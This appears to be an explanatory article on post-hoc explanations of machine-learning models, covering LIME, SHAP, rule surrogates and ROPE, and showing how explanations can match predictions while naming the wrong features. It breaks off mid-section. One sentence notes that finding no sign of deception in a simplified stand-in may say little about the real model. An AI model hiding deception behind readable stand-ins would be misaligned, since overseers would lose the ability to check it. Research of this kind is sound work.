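# How High-Fidelity Post-Hoc Explanations Can Mislead Their Users

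## Post-hoc explanations and what fidelity measures

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour, produced after training by a method separate from the model. People need such explanations because many of the most accurate models are black boxes, whose internal workings users cannot follow. A deep neural network may contain millions of numbers, and a judge, doctor or loan officer who looked through them would learn nothing about why the network flagged a particular person. One alternative is to use a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules. But nobody knows how to build a readable equivalent of many modern systems, including large language models, and Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that post-hoc methods are then often the only tools available.

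An imaginary lender trains a model on its past loans. The model uses an applicant's income, outstanding debt, and number of late payments in the last two years to estimate the probability that the applicant will default. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated probability is above 50 percent. One applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000, and has made two late payments. The model estimates her risk at 62 percent, so the lender turns her down.

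An applicant who wants to know why the model gave a particular output for her needs a local explanation, which covers a single prediction. A regulator who wants to know how the model treats applicants in general needs a global explanation, which describes the model as a whole. Local explanations also suit a loan officer who reviews every decision, while global ones suit someone who must vet the model before it starts making decisions without human review.

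### A rule list that imitates the whole model

Global explanations are often surrogates, simple models fitted to imitate the black box. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar, Caruana and Leskovec, 2017) describes how to build a surrogate from if-then rules, using only the black box's outputs. The method starts with a table of past cases and the label the black box assigns to each. For the lender, the labels are "default" and "repay", and the method does not use data on whether applicants actually repaid. A standard data-mining routine then lists the combinations of conditions that are common in the table, such as "debt above £10,000 and at least one late payment".

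An algorithm picks a small set of two-level rules from these candidates. In each rule, an outer condition selects a group of applicants and inner conditions assign labels within the group. The algorithm uses a score that rises with the number of applicants the rules cover and falls with each applicant to whom a rule gives a different label from the black box's. The score also falls when rules overlap or grow long. Hard limits cap the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Finding the best possible set takes too much computation for all but small tables, so the algorithm starts with the best single rule and keeps deleting and swapping rules as long as the score improves by enough.

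For the lender, the result might be:

- If debt is above £10,000: one or more late payments means default; none means repay.
- If debt is £10,000 or less: three or more late payments means default; fewer means repay.

Anyone can read this in ten seconds, and the refused applicant can find herself in the first line.

### Explaining one decision

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also fits a surrogate, but only near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still be close to a straight line in the neighbourhood of a single case. To explain the refusal, LIME makes a large number of variants of the application by switching some of its details off. In a text, that means deleting words; in an image, greying out patches; on a loan form it could mean substituting another applicant's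 value. Each variant goes through the black box. LIME then fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving more weight to variants that stay close to the original:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z,\,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

$x$ is the application and $\xi(x)$ is its explanation. $G$ is the family of simple models to choose from, usually linear formulas with one coefficient per feature. Each variant is represented both as a full input $z$ that the black box can process and as a string of ones and zeros $z'$ that records which details are still switched on. The black box's output on the variant is $f(z)$, the simple formula's output is $g(z')$, and the error is the squared difference between them. The weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between variant and original grows, and the user controls how fast by setting the width $\sigma$.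 With $\sigma=1$, a variant at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and a variant at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity; Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of features. The coefficients of the chosen formula are the explanation.

Methods like this became popular because they reveal bad models. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on posts held back from training. The words LIME marked as most influential included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that if the black box curves sharply even close to the input, there may be no linear formula that fits it. They propose measuring the fit on the sampled variants and showing that figure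 to the user.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, gives each feature a score by a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members. In SHAP the features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. The score of feature $i$ is

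$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ and $|F|$ count their members. The value function $v(S)$ is what the model would output with only the features in $S$ known, so the square bracket is the change in output when $i$ joins the group. If the features arrive in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). The Shapley value of $i$ is therefore the average change in output when $i$ arrives, taken over all arrival orders.

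Suppose the value function for the refused applicant looks like this:

| Known features | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Income | 26% |
| Debt | 30% |
| Late payments | 32% |
| Income and debt | 38% |
| Income and late payments | 40% |
| Debt and late payments | 52% |
| All three | 62% |

Late payments add 12 points if they are included first, 14 after income alone, 22 after debt alone and 24 after both. The weights for these four cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the score for late payments is 18 points. The same calculation gives 16 points for debt and 8 for income. Adding the three scores to the average of 20 percent gives exactly 62 percent.

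Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given value function, only Shapley values have three properties together: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof does not cover how to fill in the table. The lender's model cannot run on an application with no income in it, so somebody has to decide how to fill the gap, and that decision changes what the scores mean. The table also doubles in length with each new feature. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP avoids computing the whole table by fitting a weighted regression on a sample of cases, much as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values.

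Gradient explanations are cheaper. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with image classifiers and asked how sensitive the score $S_c$ for a class $c$, such as "dog", is to each pixel. Near a particular image $I_0$ they replace the network with a straight-line approximation:

$$S_c(I)\approx w^{\top}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

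The vector $w$ holds one derivative per pixel, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel changes, and $b$ is a constant. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives all the derivatives. A saliency map shows their sizes as an image, in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. For the lender, the equivalent is the rate at which predicted risk rises with each extra pound of debt. The backward pass requires access to the network's internals, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP need only outputs. A rate of change at one point can also be a poor guide to how much a feature has contributed overall. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. The output rises by 0.993 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, but the curve is so flat by $x=1$ that the gradient there is only 0.034, and a gradient explanation would rate the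 feature as almost irrelevant.

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, without giving any scores. For example, a lender refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted her at £45,000, with everything else the same. Both figures come from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed such explanations as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, without the company having to disclose how its model works. Ideally the change is the smallest that would alter the decision. But there may be several ways to get accepted (clearing some of the debt might also work), and Wachter and colleagues think a varied set of counterfactuals is often more useful than the single nearest one, since some things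 are easier for a person to change than others.

### Computing fidelity

How good is the rule list as an explanation of the lender's model? The usual answer is its fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, define it by way of the relative error between an explanation $E$ and a black box $B$:

$$L(E,B)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\bigl[\ell(E(x),B(x))\bigr],\qquad \text{fidelity}=1-L(E,B)$$

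$E(x)$ and $B(x)$ are the labels that the explanation and the black box give to input $x$. The loss $\ell$ measures their disagreement; the simplest version is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. $\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}$ is the average over inputs drawn from the distribution $p(x)$, which describes how common each kind of applicant is. With the simple loss, fidelity is the share of applicants to whom the explanation and the black box give the same label.

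Here are ten applicants from the lender's ordinary business, with the refused applicant as number 1.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Late payments | Black box | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £30,000 | £12,000 | 2 | default | default |
| 2 | £52,000 | £4,000 | 0 | repay | repay |
| 3 | £41,000 | £8,000 | 1 | repay | repay |
| 4 | £24,000 | £15,000 | 3 | default | default |
| 5 | £38,000 | £11,000 | 0 | repay | repay |
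| 6 | £27,000 | £6,000 | 4 | default | default |
| 7 | £66,000 | £14,000 | 1 | repay | default |
| 8 | £35,000 | £3,000 | 0 | repay | repay |
| 9 | £29,000 | £13,000 | 1 | default | default |
| 10 | £45,000 | £9,000 | 2 | repay | repay |

The labels differ only for applicant 7. Each applicant counts for a tenth, so the relative error is 0.1 and the fidelity is 0.9.

That figure depends on the mix of applicants. Suppose the lender opens a branch in a richer district, where half the applicants resemble number 7 and the other nine types make up the rest. The relative error rises to 0.5 and the fidelity drops to 0.5, although neither the model nor the rule list has changed. Average fidelity over typical inputs can be high even when the explanation is wrong for every member of an unusual group. Fidelity is also separate from accuracy. If the black box is wrong about applicant 4, a rule list that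 repeats the mistake is still counted as correct for that applicant.

The larger omission is how the black box arrives at its labels. The black box enters the formula only through its outputs, $B(x)$, so two models that give the same labels for entirely different reasons have the same fidelity score with any given explanation. Income appears nowhere in the rules, yet the counterfactual shows that the model's decision on applicant 1 depends on it: the answer is no at £30,000 and yes at £45,000. A regulator who had only the rule list and its 90 percent fidelity score would wrongly conclude that the model ignores income. When features are correlated, this kind of mistake is possible even with a perfect score.

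### Faithfulness, and the quarrel over measuring it

The regulator wanted faithfulness from the rule list. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually relies on. Many papers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as synonyms, so it is easy to take a high agreement rate as evidence of what a model relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to separate faithfulness from the other qualities they want in an explanation. They also wanted to treat it as a matter of degree, because an all-or-nothing standard may be impossible for any explanation to meet.

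For lists of scores the distinction is unavoidable. "Late payments 18, debt 16, income 8" assigns no label to the next applicant, so there is nothing to compare with the black box's labels. SHAP scores do add up to the output they explain, but they do so by construction, and that cannot show whether the 42 points are divided correctly. Researchers therefore test attribution scores in other ways, mostly by changing the input and watching the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common tests:

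- Comprehensiveness deletes the top-scoring features and records how far the output falls. A large fall is good.
- Sufficiency keeps only the top-scoring features and records how far the output falls. A small fall is good.
- Infidelity treats the scores as forecasts of how much the output will change under given alterations of the input, and averages the squared errors. Low is good. (Despite its name, it is a different quantity from $L(E,B)$.)

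Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which these three reasonable-sounding measures each give the best score to a different explanation of the same prediction. Their model has four features, each on or off, and outputs 20 when all are on. Switching off only the first, second, third or fourth feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. They compare three candidate explanations, using the two highest-scoring features of each for the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests.

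| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The scores in the top row perfectly predict the effect of each single-feature deletion, but they rank last on both of the other tests because the features work in combination. Features 1 and 2 have the highest scores in that row, but keeping only those two preserves almost none of the output, which falls to 1. Deleting features 3 and 4 leaves the same pair, which is why the bottom row scores best on comprehensiveness.

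Shanklin and colleagues examine eight such measures and conclude that measurement error does not explain the disagreement. A list of scores can be read as a forecast of what happens when each feature changes, or as a selection of the features that matter most, and the list doesn't show which reading is intended. Each measure tests only one reading. They think the person using the explanation has to choose the reading that suits the purpose and defend that choice. This seems right, but it leaves a lender with an incentive to pick whichever test gives its explanations the highest score.

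Deletion tests can also mislead by creating unusual inputs. An application with its debt figure blanked out may resemble nothing in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason rather than because debt mattered. Researchers can retrain the model without the deleted features, but the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. Another check is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and compute the explanation again. If the explanation barely changes, it depends little on what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey hold that a good explanation must pass this check, but that uninformative ones can pass it too. They know of no ground truth for attributions in general and no single measure that beats the rest. The nearest thing to a known answer comes from experiments in which researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the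 model has learned to use it, and then see whether the explanation ranks it near the top.

Actual practice is less rigorous than this. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. About 71 percent used feature attribution, 44 percent said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24 percent either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small.

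Developers who optimise fidelity generally assume that if a black box is biased, a high-fidelity explanation of it will show the bias. Lakkaraju and Bastani doubted this in 2020, and listed three problems that the fidelity score does not capture:

- An explanation may fail to capture the causal relationships between the input features and the black box's predictions.
- The same black box may have several high-fidelity explanations that look quite different from one another.
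- An explanation may change greatly when the input changes only slightly.

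## How an explanation can match every prediction and name the wrong features

The rule list for the lender's model left out income and still matched the model's predictions for nine in ten applicants. Lakkaraju and Bastani use an example with only two features to prove that even matching every prediction does not rule out such omissions.

Their theory starts from how a person decides whether to trust a model she cannot read. They assume she expects the model to use certain desired features and avoid certain prohibited ones, such as race, and is indifferent to the rest. She trusts the model if its explanation includes the desired features, contains no prohibited ones, and has a relative error no higher than a tolerance $\epsilon_+$. If she could read the model itself, she would judge it by the same features. An explanation is potentially misleading when it leads her to a different decision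 from the one she would reach by reading the model.

Theorem 3.1 states that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading. In the proof, $x_1$ is a desired feature and $x_2$ a prohibited one. The values of $x_1$ follow a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The black box and its explanation are

$$B(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{I}[x_2\ge 0],\qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{I}[x_1\ge 0]$$

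where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Everyone has $x_1=x_2$, so the labels always match, the relative error is 0 and the fidelity is 100 percent. But the model runs entirely on the prohibited feature, and the explanation mentions only the desired one.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no explanation can have perfect fidelity, because it would then equal the model and make the model unnecessary. This is true if the two are compared on every conceivable input. But fidelity is an average over the inputs that $p(x)$ produces, and in this example $p(x)$ never produces a person whose $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

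### When the correlation is imperfect

Real features rarely match exactly. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard Gaussians with correlation $r$. Then $x_2=r\,x_1+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,z$, where $z$ is another standard Gaussian, independent of $x_1$. Plot each person as a point with coordinates $(x_1,z)$. The points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Each rule cuts the plane in half along a line through the origin, and the two lines cross at an angle of $\arccos r$. The rules disagree only about points in the two wedges between the lines, which together take up $2\arccos r$ of the full circle's $2\pi$. So

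$$P(E=B)=1-\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

| Correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Fidelity of the wrong explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 95.5% |
| 0.95 | 89.9% |
| 0.9 | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 0 | 50% |

With no correlation, the explanation does no better than a coin toss. At a correlation of 0.95, it scores about the same as the lender's rule list, although it is built entirely on a feature the model does not use.

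The mismatches would not raise much suspicion either. At a correlation of 0.99, $x_1$ and $x_2$ typically differ by about 0.14, so the rules disagree almost exclusively about people who are close to the threshold on both features. An auditor who checked the errors would find borderline cases, and would probably attribute the errors to the explanation being simple.

Correlation can also make an explanation include a feature that the model never used. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to score the risk that a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS. The linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partially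 reconstructed COMPAS and found that its scores do not seem to be linear in age. Once they subtracted a curved age term, what remained did not necessarily depend on race. Age is correlated with race in these data, so a linear model that misrepresents the effect of age can put weight on race to compensate. COMPAS may still depend on race, since its formula was secret, but ProPublica's linear model was weak evidence about which features COMPAS uses.

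### Rebuilding a forbidden feature from permitted ones

A single permitted feature rarely has a correlation of 0.99 with a forbidden one, but several features with weaker correlations can together substitute for it. Lakkaraju and Bastani give the example of reconstructing race from correlated features such as zip code, and Theorem 3.2 gives the amount of fidelity an explanation loses through this kind of substitution.

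Suppose the lender's model $B$ uses applicants' ethnic group, and the lender wants to show a regulator a rule list that doesn't mention it. The theorem needs three quantities:

- $L(E,B)$ is the relative error of $E$, the best rule list for $B$ when any feature is allowed.
- $\epsilon_R=L(B_+,B)$ is the restriction error. $B_+$ is the best model that the regulator would find acceptable, so it does without ethnic group. If postcode, employer and first language pin down ethnic group well, $B_+$ can give nearly the same labels as $B$ and $\epsilon_R$ is close to zero.
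- $\epsilon_A=L(E_+,B_+)-L(E',B_+)$ is the acceptable relative error. $E'$ is the best rule list of any kind for $B_+$, and $E_+$ is the best acceptable one. The gap should be small, because nobody needs ethnic group to describe a model that doesn't use it. (The published paper prints the two terms in the wrong order.)

The acceptable rule list $E_+$ then satisfies

$$L(E_+,B)\le L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A$$

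The proof relies on the fact that if two labels differ, any third label must differ from at least one of them. Errors therefore add up like distances: going from one model to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. This gives

$$L(E_+,B)\le L(E_+,B_+)+\epsilon_R=L(E',B_+)+\epsilon_A+\epsilon_R\le L(E,B_+)+\epsilon_A+\epsilon_R\le L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A$$

The middle inequality holds because $E'$ is the best rule list for $B_+$, so $E$ cannot do better. The bound includes $\epsilon_R$ twice because the argument goes through $B_+$ twice.

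Suppose the best unrestricted rule list is wrong about 2 percent of applicants, the best model without ethnic group disagrees with the real one on 3 percent, and leaving ethnic group out of the rules adds another 1 percent error. The error of the rule list that the regulator sees is then at most 2 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 9 percent. If she accepts anything above 90 percent fidelity, she will trust a model that she would reject if she could read it. With a restriction error of 20 percent instead of 3, the bound would be 43 percent, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that a misleading rule list could pass her test, though one might still exist. These numbers are invented, but in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, a rule list that didn't mention race or gender matched 98.2 percent of the labels of a model that used both.

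### Changing one feature at a time

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) takes a position on which naming the wrong features need not matter if the labels are right. It borrows from constructive empiricism, a view in the philosophy of science on which a good theory has to fit all the available observations but need not describe the hidden reality behind them. A surrogate should likewise reproduce the black box's output on every available observation, with no claim to show its true reasoning. This standard is stricter than ordinary practice, which tolerates some mismatches, and the $x_1$ rule meets it. The position is consistent, but anyone who adopts it cannot use the rule to assure a regulator that the model ignores $x_2$. Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

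Regulators often need to know which feature a model used. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a moving company whose hiring model receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. If the model uses lifting ability, the company may have a legal defence of business necessity, which it would not have for using gender.

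To find out, an analyst changes one feature and leaves the others alone. In the example, the model approves 20 percent of women. The analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value, and the number approved stays the same. She then does this with lifting ability, and women's hiring rises by 20 percent. So the model was using lifting ability. Datta and colleagues define the influence of feature $i$ as

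$$\iota(i)=Q(X)-Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

$Q$ is the quantity the analyst cares about, here the share of women hired. $X$ is the real input, and $X_{-i}U_i$ is the same input with feature $i$ replaced by a random draw from that feature's distribution. The random draw breaks the feature's correlation with everything else.

The same procedure distinguishes the two rules in Theorem 3.1. If $x_2$ is changed to −1 for a person with $x_1=x_2=1$, the black box's label flips but the explanation's label does not. Replacing $x_2$ at random across the whole population changes the black box's label for half of all people and the explanation's label for nobody. Replacing $x_1$ does the reverse. By this measure, the two rules depend on entirely different features, although their fidelity score is perfect.

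Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found a milder version of the same gap between real systems. They tested whether researchers can study an open language model in place of a closed one that they cannot inspect. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short texts, deleted one sentence at a time, and recorded how much each model's confidence changed. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.718 for confidence in the answers and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions. Part of the higher figure arises because both models answered correctly, and the gap reversed on questions that both got right. Even so, agreement between two models' answers is a poor guide to whether the same sentences drive those answers.

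### Fitting explanations to shifted data

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ became independent, the fidelity of the $x_1$ rule would drop from 100 to 50 percent. An explanation that has to keep its fidelity when the data change therefore has a reason to use the right feature. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, turned this into a method called ROPE (RObust Post hoc Explanations). ROPE looks for the explanation with the smallest error under the worst shift in a chosen set $\Delta$:

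$$\hat E=\arg\min_{E}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;L_\delta(E,B)$$

The candidates for $E$ are readable models of a chosen kind, such as rule lists. A shift $\delta$ contains an amount to add to each feature, and $L_\delta(E,B)$ is the relative error after everyone's features change by those amounts. The maximum is the error under the worst shift for a given $E$, and the minimum is taken over the candidates, so the chosen explanation is the one with the smallest worst-case error.

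Finding the worst shift for a whole population can take too much computation, so ROPE minimises a larger quantity:

$$\mathbb E_{p(x)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\bigl(E(x+\delta),B(x+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

This version uses each person's own worst shift instead of one shift for everyone. That can't lower the error, so an explanation that does well on this version does at least as well on the original.

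The set of shifts is

$$\Delta(s_0,\delta_{\max})=\{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_1\le s_0,\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\delta_{\max}\}$$

No feature may move by more than $\delta_{\max}$, and the total movement across all features may not exceed $s_0$. Lakkaraju and colleagues reason that readers of an explanation usually want to know what happens when a few features change. A cap on the number of changed features would express this more directly, but a cap on total movement is easier to compute with.

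If both limits are 1 in the two-feature example, raising everyone's $x_1$ by 0.5 and lowering their $x_2$ by 0.5 makes the rules disagree about everyone who started between −0.5 and 0.5, which is 38 percent of people. If each person gets their own worst shift, the rules disagree about everyone within 1 of zero, or 68 percent. A rule that tests $x_2$ has no error in either case, so ROPE would choose it.

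For linear explanations, the algorithm estimates at each training step which shift would increase the error most, then adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error under that shift. For rule lists, it draws random shifts and counts a rule as wrong about a person if the black box gives a different label to any shifted copy of that person's data.

ROPE comes with a guarantee about single features, Proposition 3.6. It applies when the outputs are numbers and $\ell$ is the absolute difference between them. If the larger quantity above is at most $\epsilon$, then for any feature $i$ and any change $c$ of up to $\delta_{\max}$,

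$$\mathbb E_{p(x)}\Bigl|\bigl(\hat E(x+c\alpha)-\hat E(x)\bigr)-\bigl(B(x+c\alpha)-B(x)\bigr)\Bigr|\le 2\epsilon$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 for feature $i$ and 0 for all the others. Each bracket is the effect of changing only feature $i$. On average the explanation is within $\epsilon$ of the black box before the change and within $\epsilon$ after it, so the two effects differ by at most $2\epsilon$.

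Suppose an explanation of the lender's risk estimates has a worst-case error of 3 percentage points, and a certain rise in debt adds 15 points to the model's estimate. The explanation can misstate that increase by at most 6 points, 3 for each of the two estimates being compared, so it has to include debt. But if belonging to some ethnic group added 5 points, the explanation could leave that out and stay within the guarantee. Ordinary fidelity doesn't guarantee that an explanation will include even a large effect.

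### How well ROPE works

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on records of 31,000 defendants released on bail, 19,000 school pupils and 22,000 hospital patients. The defendants came from two states, the pupils from two school districts and the patients from two Californian counties. The team built each explanation on data from one place and measured its fidelity in both. The black box was a five-layer neural network that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a pupil would graduate on time, or whether a patient had diabetes.

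They compared ROPE with LIME, SHAP and MUSE, a method that builds two-level rule lists like the lender's. LIME and SHAP explain single predictions, so the comparison used a small collection of their local explanations and applied the nearest one to each person. Some versions of ROPE used one explanation for everybody, and others used a separate explanation for each of several subgroups.

| Fidelity at home → elsewhere | Bail | School | Health |
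|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one linear model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | **0.82 → 0.77** | **0.73 → 0.71** | **0.84 → 0.78** |

The version with several rule sets scores best in every column, both on the original data and after the move. This result is stronger than it may look, since nobody designed the difference between two states to fit inside $\Delta$. The single-explanation versions are less impressive, because a small drop means little when fidelity is low to begin with. The linear model loses nothing when it moves between school districts, but it starts at 0.57, and in the bail data both single versions end up below LIME and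 SHAP even after the move. Results were similar when the black boxes were gradient-boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines, with drops of up to 5 percent for ROPE and 13 to 26 percent for MUSE.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used synthetic data to change one property at a time. When they changed only the correlations between features, ROPE's fidelity fell by less than 10 percent, and all three competing methods did substantially worse. When they changed only the averages, LIME and SHAP came much closer to ROPE.

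None of this shows directly that ROPE picks the right features. To test that, the researchers used "black boxes" that were themselves readable models, so they could compare each explanation with the original. They trained the original on bail data from one state and built the explanation on data from the other. ROPE's explanations were closer to the originals than those of the other methods, but still differed from them substantially. For a linear original, the distance between the two sets of coefficients was 2.69 for ROPE, 4.37 for LIME and 4.28 for SHAP. For a rule-based original, ROPE's several rule sets shared an average of 16.2 features and 6.3 rules with it, while MUSE's rules shared 11.8 features and 4.4 rules.

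The user also has to choose which shifts to cover. The guarantee only covers changes within $\Delta$, so if she sets $\delta_{\max}$ too low, the explanation will fail on larger changes. If she sets it too high, the explanation has to fit the black box on inputs that no applicant will ever have, and because it can use only a few rules, it may fit real applicants less well.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added random noise to five numerical features of US census records, including age, weekly hours and capital gains. About 73 percent of the resulting variants broke a physical constraint, for example by having a negative capital gain or a working week of more than 168 hours. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. Burger did not test ROPE, but many people have a capital gain of exactly zero, so even a tiny downward shift would make their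 records impossible. SHAP can also create impossible records when it fills in absent features.

Drawing variants from real neighbouring records, which Burger also tried, keeps the values possible but also keeps the correlations that made $x_1$ and $x_2$ indistinguishable. To tell them apart, an analyst has to run the black box on a record with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$. If no real person has those values, it is debatable how much the output should count.

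### Later work on shifted data

Later work supports ROPE's starting point. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80 percent of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's fidelity, where 1 is a perfect match, was about 0.65 within that range and 0.289 for the poorest tenth. For the richest tenth it stayed at about 0.65, but the surrogate predicted actual prices better than the network did there, so the steady fidelity score did not mean that the network still worked.

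Tests of faithfulness can also fail on new data. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) concludes that two such tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can be misleading on text from an unfamiliar domain, and recommends comparing every explanation with randomly assigned scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that methods that explain image classifiers by selecting the patches that matter perform poorly on unfamiliar images, and improves their performance there by taking the model's uncertainty into account when selecting patches.

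Access to a network's internals does not remove the problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to close nested brackets correctly. They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets a model attends to, as researchers often do to make a network readable. A model simplified to four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model diverged considerably from it. A different simplification slightly outperformed the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. Someone who studied only the simplified models would have underestimated the original in the first case and overestimated it in the second. *Understanding AI from the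 Inside* (2026) raises the same worry about safety checks, since it is unclear what researchers can conclude about a model if they find no sign of deception in a readable stand-in.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a repair for methods that train a small network to break a language model's internal activity into a dictionary of features, each with its own direction. New kinds of text make the model use different directions, and the dictionary no longer lines up with them. The repair rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then refits it, which took under three seconds on two small models. For GPT-2 Small on prompts designed to induce hallucinations, it raised comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, from 0.74 to 0.96. Rotation alone fully aligned the dictionary with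 the new directions, but comprehensiveness fell to 0.44, so alignment alone did not guarantee faithfulness. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the full repair raised comprehensiveness only from 0.789 to 0.794. The repair also needs about 2,000 samples of the model's activity on the new text, so it can be used only after the shift has occurred, whereas a user of ROPE has to guess the shift beforehand.

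## What attribution scores say about causes

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that her debt added 16 points to her predicted risk of default. She might conclude that the model would have predicted a lower risk if her form had shown less debt, and also that paying off some of the debt would make her less likely to default. Anyone with access to the model can check the first conclusion by changing the debt on the form and running the model again. The conclusion about paying off debt concerns her finances, and it could be false even if the score describes the model perfectly.

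### How SHAP fills in missing features

To compute SHAP's value function $v(S)$, an analyst needs a rule for filling in the features outside $S$, the group of known features. Interventional SHAP draws the missing features from the background data without regard to the known ones. Conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that share the known values:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

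Here $x_S$ holds the applicant's values for the known features, and $X_{\bar S}$ holds random values for the rest. If the features are independent, the two versions are identical. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but their Kernel SHAP approximates it with the interventional one because that is much easier to compute.

When features are correlated, the versions can differ on whether a feature matters at all. Consider the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2$, where each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the two are always equal. This is a binary variant of the example in which an explanation with perfect fidelity named the wrong feature. The input to explain is $(1,1)$.

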